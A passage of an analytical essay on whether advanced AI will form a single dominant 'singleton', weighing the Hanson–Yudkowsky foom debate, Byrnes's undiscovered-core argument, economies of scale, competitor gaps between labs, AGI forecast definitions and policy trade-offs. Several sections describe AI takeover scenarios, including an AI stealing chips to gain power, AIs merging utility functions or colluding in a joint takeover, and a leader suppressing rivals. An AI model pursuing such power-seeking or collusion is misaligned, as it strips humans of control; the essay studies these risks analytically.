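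| The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for complete world domination | Intelligence that converts quickly into money, weapons or influence | Factories, experiments and armed opponents slow the leader down |
| The winner makes its position permanent | Both the means and the wish to stop every challenger | The winner shares power or splits into factions |

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole argument has a 0.8^5 ≈ 33% chance of holding. At 50% per step, the chance is about 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, and a singleton could also form in other ways.

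The architecture of the AI matters mainly to the claim about insights. If a few insights explain all of intelligence, a system built on them would probably be integrated, because the same machinery would serve every ability. But developers could also build an integrated system through thousands of small improvements spread across many companies, and then nobody would have much of a lead.

The argument can also work without self-improvement. The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two reasons to expect a sudden jump. An AI might improve itself, or general intelligence might have a threshold, so that a machine becomes far more powerful once the last piece is in place.

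### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Hanson debated these steps with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at making tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the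 early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped researchers, but the researchers still had ordinary human brains. An AI that improved its own design would become a better researcher. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

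Much of their disagreement was about what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large pieces. Suppose a system's quality is a score out of 100, and each project has an even chance of finding each useful idea. If there are four ideas worth 25 points each, the standard deviation of the projects' scores is 25 points, and one project in 16 finds all four. If there are 10,000 ideas worth 0.01 points each, the standard deviation is half a point. The average project scores 50 in both cases, but only in the first is one project likely to get far ahead of the others.

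Hanson listed other conditions that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. Information leaks to rivals, shared standards let them use it, and firms that buy from each other share in each other's gains. He thought these conditions explained why farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, after which only one form of life left descendants.

Past innovation mostly supports Hanson. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he pointed to records of the best locomotive at each date, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, in every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He accepted that DeepMind's AlphaGo was a large jump, but no larger than others in the history of computing.

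The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that suddenly jumped ahead of their past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports only about five verified jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, plus several likely ones. The search was incomplete, but the group found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception.

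This evidence is more useful for predicting ordinary inventions than for ruling out an extraordinary one. Hanson's method also forecast timing poorly. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may have little to do with how much it improves a machine.

Language models give some support to both sides. The transformer was a simple idea with enormous effects, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but developers needed years of engineering and far more computing power to build today's systems from it. A large insight also doesn't give its discoverer a lasting lead if everyone can read about it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

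### Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks

When Hanson defended Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services, he noticed that he and Drexler were making different arguments against a takeover by one AI. Hanson (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Tasks are lumpy if one system that does many of them is much more efficient than several systems that divide them up. Drexler's critics mostly expected tasks to be lumpy, and so expected competition to favour services too broad to be safe.

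Hanson compared this to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. A carmaker might design its own engines, because they have to fit the rest of the car closely, but buy tyres, because a contract can specify exactly what it needs. Firms grow when they have many things to coordinate tightly or can't write good contracts for them. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to end up running everything, but most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would grow that large. Hanson suspected AI researchers were repeating the mistake.

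The comparison also suggests that governments worried about giant AI services could start by removing causes of firm size that have nothing to do with efficient production. Hanson lists several for large technology firms, including pools of shared patents, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

General models now do much of the work that Drexler expected specialised services to do, so tasks have so far turned out lumpier than Hanson's comparison suggested. But several companies sell such models, so broad systems can coexist with close competition, and in that case integration doesn't produce a singleton.

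### AI and economies of scale

The comparison with firms could fail if AI removes what limits their size. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would do this. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of managing people with different aims grows faster than their number. If every worker were a copy of one AGI devoted to the chief executive, most of that cost would disappear.

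For example, suppose each employee produces $100,000 a year and each pair of employees costs $10 a year to coordinate. In a company of 10,000 people, one more employee adds 10,000 pairs, which cost $100,000, so the company has no reason to grow further. If AI workers cut the cost per pair to 10 cents, the company could grow to a million workers. If coordination were free, nothing in this calculation would stop it from running the whole economy.

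Dai concludes that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused. This would move the world toward a singleton, even without a sudden breakthrough.

Even copies of an AI with identical aims have to share information, and handoffs between them can lower the quality of the work, as in Anchan and Sen's model. AI might also make it cheaper to negotiate and enforce contracts between firms, which would favour buying from other firms over doing the work in-house. Whether firms grow would depend on whether the cost of coordinating work within them fell further than the cost of contracting between them.

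Economies of scale also don't explain why only one country would win. If several countries had similar AI and all reorganised in this way, the result would be several giant economies. One of them would pull ahead only if it already had much better AI, moved much sooner or started with far more resources.

### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered core

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the best-developed recent case for a sudden winner. Byrnes argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. Byrnes also argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that once somebody finds it, it should take little extra work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field.

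Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets, and a person who wants to learn industrial design doesn't need a different kind.

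Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to run an AI of this kind at the level of a person, and even to train it. He expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't rely on self-improvement. He uses a formula from Bostrom:

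rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Many people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that recalcitrance is high and rising but that AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the right discovery, so that a small team could make rapid progress with ordinary effort.

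The brain is good evidence that a compact learning method can produce general intelligence, but weaker evidence that the last stretch of research would be short. Language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a short guide, yet they took years to become useful. Evolution can only build a brain through a series of working versions, so partial versions of the new algorithm might be useful too. Developers would probably run them in large data centres, or combine them with language models, long before they fitted on a graphics card.

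Byrnes answers that nobody would notice the partial versions, because they could do nothing that language models couldn't already do better. This is reasonable, and becomes more so as language models improve. But the same improvements count against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution that nobody could find, and mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of it by November 2026. Stronger language models could help many groups find the missing core at about the same time. They would also make the world better able to resist domination by the new system.

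Another objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, raised by AI Impacts, is that humans may owe their success more to language and the ability to share discoveries than to much better individual brains. *AGIs as collectives*, an online essay, similarly argues that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, but millions of humans built up a culture that made it possible. This suggests that power comes from large groups that accumulate knowledge, which makes it harder to see how a single machine in a basement could take over the world.

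A single winner is also in tension with Byrnes's expectation that tens of thousands of groups will be able to train such an AI once they know how. The first such AI would have to secure its position before the others caught up, so his argument depends on secrecy or a very large first-mover advantage. As an example of such an advantage, he suggests that an AI that stole some computer chips would become better at stealing more.

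### How close the competitors are

Data from May 2026 show that no developer of language models was far ahead of the others. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best scores were 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta. OpenAI's main model had gained about eight points in the previous eight and a half months, so the gap between first and fourth place was about four months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so even the order of the four companies is uncertain.

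The order also changes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and the best-scoring models listed from OpenAI and Google scored 53 each.

Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Such models limit how long a leading company can keep an ability to itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

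Other measurements give longer delays, especially for hacking, which could matter more in a struggle for power than an average score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its own estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking ability. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared benchmarks that have public questions with ones that keep them secret.

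| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

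The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. All these figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead could be longer.

Followers may also keep up partly by training on the leaders' outputs. If a company stopped releasing its best models, followers couldn't train on their outputs, and the company's lead might grow. This evidence doesn't bear on Byrnes's argument, because we can't infer from the gaps between language models how far ahead the discoverer of a different algorithm would be.

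### What a three-month lead is worth

The advantage a company gains from being a few months ahead depends on how fast AI ability is growing. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every six months. A company three months ahead then has 2^(3/6) ≈ 1.4 times the ability of its nearest rival. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one week, the same three months would contain about 13 doublings, and the leader would have roughly 2^13 = 8,192 times the ability. Even if the rival made exactly the same progress three months later, it would face an overwhelmingly more capable opponent in the meantime.

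The short gaps of 2026 are good evidence that nobody has a decisive advantage now, but weaker evidence about what would happen if progress were much faster. Others would catch up with a leader that pulled ahead if it reached a limit or had to wait for new factories and slow experiments. AI Impacts says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large break from past trends.

The leader would also need opportunities to turn ability into power. Byrnes calls these "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They include profitable businesses that nobody has started, unsecured computers and people unprotected from manipulation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor as the best-known defender of gradual progress. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these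 opportunities before a dangerous AI arrived.

Byrnes doubts that they could do so in time, because each more capable generation would see opportunities that the previous one had missed. How much this matters depends on the size of the steps between generations. If AI ability rises a thousandfold in two equal steps, each generation is about 32 times as capable as the last. With five steps the factor is 4, and with twenty it is 1.4. Byrnes thinks that even with five steps, one of them would be large enough for a takeover, and that progress gradual enough to prevent this is implausible. Language models have improved through many releases from several companies, which is closer to the gradual case, but future progress may not follow the same pattern.

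Even a decisive advantage wouldn't automatically create a singleton. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind more powerful than any other doesn't have to kill people or tell them what to do. If it left its rivals alone, they might eventually catch up. Bostrom describes how a leader could prevent this by blocking competitors' research into the technologies that matter for its security, then using surveillance and perhaps mind control against challengers at home. A singleton with such tools might last indefinitely.

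### Singletons without an integrated AI

A singleton could also form without an integrated AI. A government might own separate systems for hacking, designing weapons, running factories and watching its population. None of them would have to be general, and engineers could replace each one independently. If nobody else had anything comparable, controlling all of them could still give the government a decisive advantage.

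Another possibility is a large number of copies of one model. *AGIs as collectives* argues that whoever trains an AGI will want to copy it many times and let the copies exchange what they learn. The group could do far more than any single copy. But copying alone doesn't create a lead. AI Impacts compares it to releasing a new audio player, which can be installed on millions of computers at once but only replaces a slightly worse one. A million copies would transform the balance of power only if each was much better than what rivals were already running. The copies would also have to keep the same aims, which might be difficult if they had different instructions and memories.

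Separate AIs with different owners could instead agree to act as one. Dai has suggested that AIs could do something like merging their utility functions, the numerical scores they give to possible outcomes. Two AIs with utilities U₁ and U₂ might build a successor that maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w reflects their bargaining power. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight for control of everything, but the fight would destroy 30% of it. Each would win half the time, so it could expect 35% of the original total. If they merged on equal terms, each could expect half of the resources to go towards its goals. Merging is better for both, as long as each can verify that the other has really handed over control. Today's language models have no explicit utility function to merge, so they would need another way to make binding agreements.

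An agreement could also spread one agent at a time, without any agent being much stronger than the others. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code could spread this way by requiring its followers to favour each other over outsiders. Suppose that an agent gives up three units of benefit by following the code, but gains one unit in better treatment for each tenth of the population that already follows it. Once more than 30% follow the code, everyone else would gain by joining.

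### Several integrated AIs in balance

Several powerful AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over, as states sometimes form alliances against the strongest. Such a balance is much easier to maintain when progress is slow. If abilities double every six months, two rivals three months behind the leader each have about 71% of its ability, so together they exceed it. If abilities double every week, it would take 8,192 rivals three months behind to match the leader, even if their abilities simply added up.

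The rivals would also have to notice a takeover attempt and be willing to resist it. The leader could try to divide them by offering one a share of the gains. AIs trained in similar ways might all miss the same danger, and AIs that can make binding agreements might prefer a joint takeover to a balance of power. Keeping the systems under different owners, with separate computers and the power to refuse each other's requests, would make both outcomes less likely. But a balance between armed rivals can lead to an arms race, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking a singleton might be desirable.

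### Bostrom's case for and against a singleton

Bostrom treats singletons as neither good nor bad in themselves. Their main advantage is that they can solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even without a war. It could stop competing groups from wasting resources in a race to colonise space. If people formed it by agreement in advance, it could also stop a small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth. And it could change the conditions of competition if evolution would otherwise favour beings whose lives were not worth living.

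The main danger is that the singleton might be a bad one. When a country adopts ruinous policies, other countries can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. These protections disappear if there is only one power, although a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself for this reason. Some singletons would also need costly layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create a singleton by force could start a war with the powers it was meant to replace, and trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

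Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international institutions. But this trend has never produced a single world power. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make central control easier, while wider use of cryptography could make it harder.

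## What forecasts about architecture and dates can settle

Bostrom expects a singleton but gave no date for it. People who have to prepare for AGI often start from forecasts of when it will arrive, but they can't tell from a date whether to prepare for one integrated system or a collection of specialists. Many forecasting questions also use definitions that already assume an answer to this.

### How a collection of specialists would score

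In November 2020, members of an online forum estimated probabilities for a list of questions about AGI. The list defined AGI as "a unified system" that is at least as good as any human at nearly every mental task that matters to the economy. A hundred separate services that could together do all of those tasks wouldn't meet this definition, even if every office used them. One participant in a related exchange of forecasts that year accepted this consequence and would count AGI as never developed if AI services did most useful work but no system had broad competence.

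Another question on the list was whether "a single AGI or AGI project" would achieve a decisive strategic advantage. The question does not cover a government that achieved such an advantage with a hundred specialised systems, even if that government then formed a singleton.

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, has used a similar condition. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the question there, and a copy on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives an earlier version of the criteria in full. The AI must be "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

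- pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it, using text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when equipped with a suitable robot
- average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain an exam answer or report its progress on the car. The criteria also rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

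These two conditions can conflict, for example in a system of four specialists behind one orchestrator. If the robot's controller sends updates to the orchestrator, the orchestrator can report to a judge which wheel the robot is fitting, so the collection behaves like a unified system. The second condition still excludes it because of how its developers built it. A general language model that calls a separate robot controller is harder to classify, since only one of its four abilities comes from a specialist.

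AI Impacts worded its questions differently in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 researchers answered at least one question. Some forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. A collection of machines could satisfy both definitions. The second even suggests a collection, because each occupation could have its own machine.

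The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) falls in between. Its panel of experts considered "a commercially available AI system" that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A company could sell a bundle of specialists as one system, and a majority of the panel would decide whether it qualified. The cost limit might matter more than the word "system". If messages between the specialists raised the bundle's running cost to six times that of human labour, it would not qualify, however well it performed.

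Two forecasts for the next two years complete the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write about "AIs", in the plural, that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

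| Forecast | What has to exist | Would a collection count? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2026 | "A single unified software system" | Not if its parts specialise in the tests | September 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, all tasks | "Unaided machines" | Yes | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, all occupations | Machines for any occupation | Yes | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | "A commercially available AI system" | Possibly, if a company sells it as one product | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
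| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "AIs" better than top experts | Yes | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | Undefined | Unclear | 2027 |

Forecasters who hold the same beliefs can appear to disagree about dates if their questions define AI differently. Suppose two forecasters both see an 80% chance that AI will match people at almost every task by 2040, and both think it equally likely to be one system or a collection. The first will answer 80% if asked about "machines", while the second will answer 40% if asked about a "unified system".

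Such questions also cannot provide evidence that general intelligence must be integrated. If only an integrated system can count as AGI, the first AGI will be integrated by definition.

The dates in the table don't show how much difference the word "unified" makes. Metaculus has the strictest condition on architecture but an earlier date than either AI Impacts question. Other differences in wording clearly matter a great deal. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the AI Impacts milestone for occupations should come no later than the one for tasks. Yet the researchers asked about occupations gave a date 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap probably comes from how people react to the wording.

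The forecast date also depends on how difficult the tests are. Metaculus has a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which also requires a unified system but sets easier tasks. In October 2025, its estimate was August 2027, about six years earlier than for the harder question.

### How firm the dates are

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metaculus estimate moved from October 2033 to September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. About 1,800 people had contributed forecasts.

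The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the panel's medians as one forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057.

AI Impacts' figures are three years old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". People who choose to take part in AI forecasting exercises tend to give earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes one such group, whose median forecast for AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

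In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

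Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone had increased the pace of progress by a factor of

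1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had predicted a less than 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

The 1.7 is uncertain, however. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests put the total speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9. If it were 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 8%. The 80% is METR's guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the detailed evidence for this.

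Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting the trend. They got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 from simple extrapolations of AI's skill at choosing experiments, the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated, and workers' own estimates of how much AI helped them. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7. The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because they all continue recent trends and several use data about one company.

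The group's dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that can shift by years within months are a weak basis for long-term plans, even though it is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes.

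The forecasters' records don't yet show whom to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to doubt the panel's later dates, though fast progress on well-defined software tasks may be weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

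### Scaled methods, new insights or a new paradigm

The 2020 list gave three routes to AGI: deep learning with small variations, one to three further insights as important as deep learning, or more than three such insights. Its example of the first route was a later GPT model with more computing power and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. That example fairly describes today's leading systems.

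Recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project mostly follow the first route. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) project how much AI speeds up programmers, how much money AI companies earn and how quickly "effective compute" grows. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as extra computing power. This is convenient for forecasting ability, but it doesn't show changes in architecture. An algorithm that made models twice as efficient could raise effective compute by the same amount as one that replaced them with a different kind of system.

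Forecasters who give later dates often expect AGI to need something new. In the 2020 exchange, one participant gave a 20% chance that existing work would lead directly to AGI within 15 years, and a 55% chance that AGI would need new insights and huge engineering projects and arrive between 2035 and 2070. A deep learning researcher thought ordinary computers would never be enough, and that only quantum computers might be. Byrnes, who argues that intelligence has an undiscovered core, also thinks something new is needed. So does a more recent critic, who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand because current systems learn too slowly and scaling won't fix that.

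None of these routes determines whether AGI will have separable parts. Developers could scale up one model, or run many copies of it under an orchestrator. A new paradigm could be integrated or modular.

A single new insight could change the answer for teams of copies. If models learned permanently from their work, for example, copies of one model would grow apart, and after a year in different jobs they might give more independent second opinions. They would also be harder to replace, because a fresh copy wouldn't know what the old one had learned.

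### Relevance against time

When AGI arrives affects how useful today's evidence will be. If it comes soon, developers will have had little time to invent anything very different, so experiments on current systems will probably apply to it, but people will have little time to act on the results. If it comes late, they will have time to act, but AGI may work differently from anything researchers can test now.

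Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI comes early. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it has the same type of architecture as present systems. If it comes late, that chance is 40%. Today's evidence is then relevant with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

If the chance of early arrival is only 30%, this falls to

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.

In this invented example, halving the chance of early arrival lowers the probability of relevance by only 15 points. A large disagreement about dates therefore need not produce a large disagreement about relevance.

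Evidence also has to arrive in time to change what people do. Suppose the chance that someone acts on a relevant finding before AGI arrives is 25% in the early case and 90% in the late one. The probability that the evidence is both relevant and used is then

- 0.54 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.9 ≈ 28% with a 60% chance of early arrival
- 0.27 × 0.25 + 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 32% with a 30% chance.

On these assumptions, the date hardly affects whether today's research is worth doing, but it has more effect on which research to do. In the early case, the most useful work is on systems that companies are about to release. In the late case, it makes more sense to study results that don't depend on a particular design, such as the limit on how much information a summary can preserve, and to develop tests that will work on unfamiliar systems.

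The example probably overstates the early case, because two systems with the same type of architecture can still respond differently to teamwork. For example, Kim and colleagues' equation failed to pick the best team for newer models, even though these were also language models.

If AGI arrives early, its architecture might also change soon afterward. If automated researchers came first, they could design and test alternatives much faster than people do. The median estimate among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was a 20% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress within two years of being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. If the speed-up came quickly, evidence about current models might apply to the first AGI but be out of date a year later.

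### Which claims can be tested in advance

One working integrated AGI would refute the necessity claim and prove the possibility claim. Until one exists, experiments can only provide evidence for or against these claims. Each time a single model learns another kind of work without getting worse at the rest, fewer abilities remain that might need a separate part.

Success with a collection would be less informative. If the first AGI were a network of specialists, that would prove separate parts are enough, but not that they are necessary. Failed attempts to build an integrated AGI wouldn't prove that separate parts are necessary either, because the developers might have used too little data or the wrong training method.

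Even a successful integrated system might not end the argument, because someone who believed that separable parts were necessary could find specialised neurons inside it and call them the parts. Such neurons would probably exist, since researchers have already found them in ordinary language models. Supporters of the necessity claim therefore have to name the parts in advance and describe a test. For example, they might predict that engineers can remove the ability to plan from any AGI without damaging its language ability. Researchers can try this on current models by finding the weights that planning needs, deleting them and testing the models' other abilities. They would also have to agree on whether a calculator or search engine counts as a part.

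However, no single demonstration can settle competitiveness for good. Suppose an integrated system costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents per job to run, while a collection of specialists costs $400 million to train and 25 cents per job to run. For ten billion jobs of equal quality, the integrated system costs $2 billion and the collection costs $2.9 billion. If running costs for both fall to a tenth, the totals become $1.1 billion and $650 million, making the collection cheaper even though neither design has changed.

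A claim that one design outperforms the other needs a date, a set of tasks and a list of prices. Researchers can test such a claim before AGI exists, but the result applies only to the systems and prices they used.

FlexOlmo compared jointly and separately trained experts on a small scale, but developers have little reason to do the same with their leading models. Once a company has a successful design, training a competitive alternative means spending heavily on a system it may never sell. If the company did run the comparison, it might keep the results secret. Outsiders would then see only that it had kept its design, and couldn't tell whether the alternative had performed worse or had never been properly tested.

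### How early investment can fix the design

A design can also win because it received more money at the start. Suppose that companies have spent $1 billion on each of two designs, and that both cost 100 units per job. Each further doubling of total spending cuts the cost of the integrated design by 20% and the cost of the modular one by 25%. If the industry puts all its new money into the integrated design until total spending on it reaches $64 billion, spending has doubled six times and the cost is

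100 × 0.8^6 ≈ 26.

The modular design still costs 100, so it looks almost four times as expensive as the integrated one. With the same investment, it would have cost 100 × 0.75^6 ≈ 18, about a third less than the integrated design. A buyer who compares the two will choose the integrated design, and each purchase pays for more work on it.

The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that something like this happened with nuclear power. The US Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, which gave that design a head start when countries began to build power stations. Other designs might have suited power stations better, but nobody developed them to the same extent.

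AI companies could become committed to a design in similar ways. They buy chips and write software to suit the models they already run, and their engineers gain experience with those models. The same could happen to a modular design if thousands of businesses built their agents around one standard for exchanging messages.

Some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can change how it divides a job among copies of a model by rewriting their instructions, perhaps in an afternoon. Replacing one general model with separately trained specialists could take years. Evidence about architecture is therefore most valuable before a large training programme or a widely used standard makes the architecture hard to change.

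### Decisions that don't need an answer

Governments and companies can avoid some of the uncertainty by basing rules on what AI can do. If a law requires extra safety tests when "a model" passes a set level of ability, a network of weaker models could do the same work without triggering the tests. A rule about the ability itself would cover both the single model and the network. Regulators would still need a way to recognise a patchwork AGI, which is harder than testing a product before release.

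They can also divide their effort. Suppose that spending a whole safety budget on testing individual models prevents 80% of the possible harm if AGI is one system, but 20% if it is a collection. Spending it all on monitoring networks has the opposite results. Splitting the budget prevents 60% in both cases. If q is the probability that AGI will be one system, testing models alone is better than splitting only when

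0.2 + 0.6q > 0.6,

which means that q must be above two thirds. By the same reasoning, monitoring networks alone is best when q is below one third. Decision-makers don't have to know what AGI will look like, only roughly where q lies.

Current forecasts don't provide that number, but forecasters could. They would estimate the chance that AI passes a given set of tests by a given deadline, once requiring a unified system and once allowing any collection of systems. If they gave 40% and 80%, they would be assigning a 50% chance that a unified system passes by the deadline, given that AI passes in either form. To estimate q, they would also have to say which kind of system they expected to pass first.

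Public funders could pay for comparisons that companies have no reason to make. A useful programme would train both designs at several sizes with equal data and computing power, and publish the results even when one design lost badly. Repeating the tests every year or two would show whether the gap between the designs was growing or shrinking as prices changed. The results would have to come out before a company ordered the chips for its next major model to influence that model.
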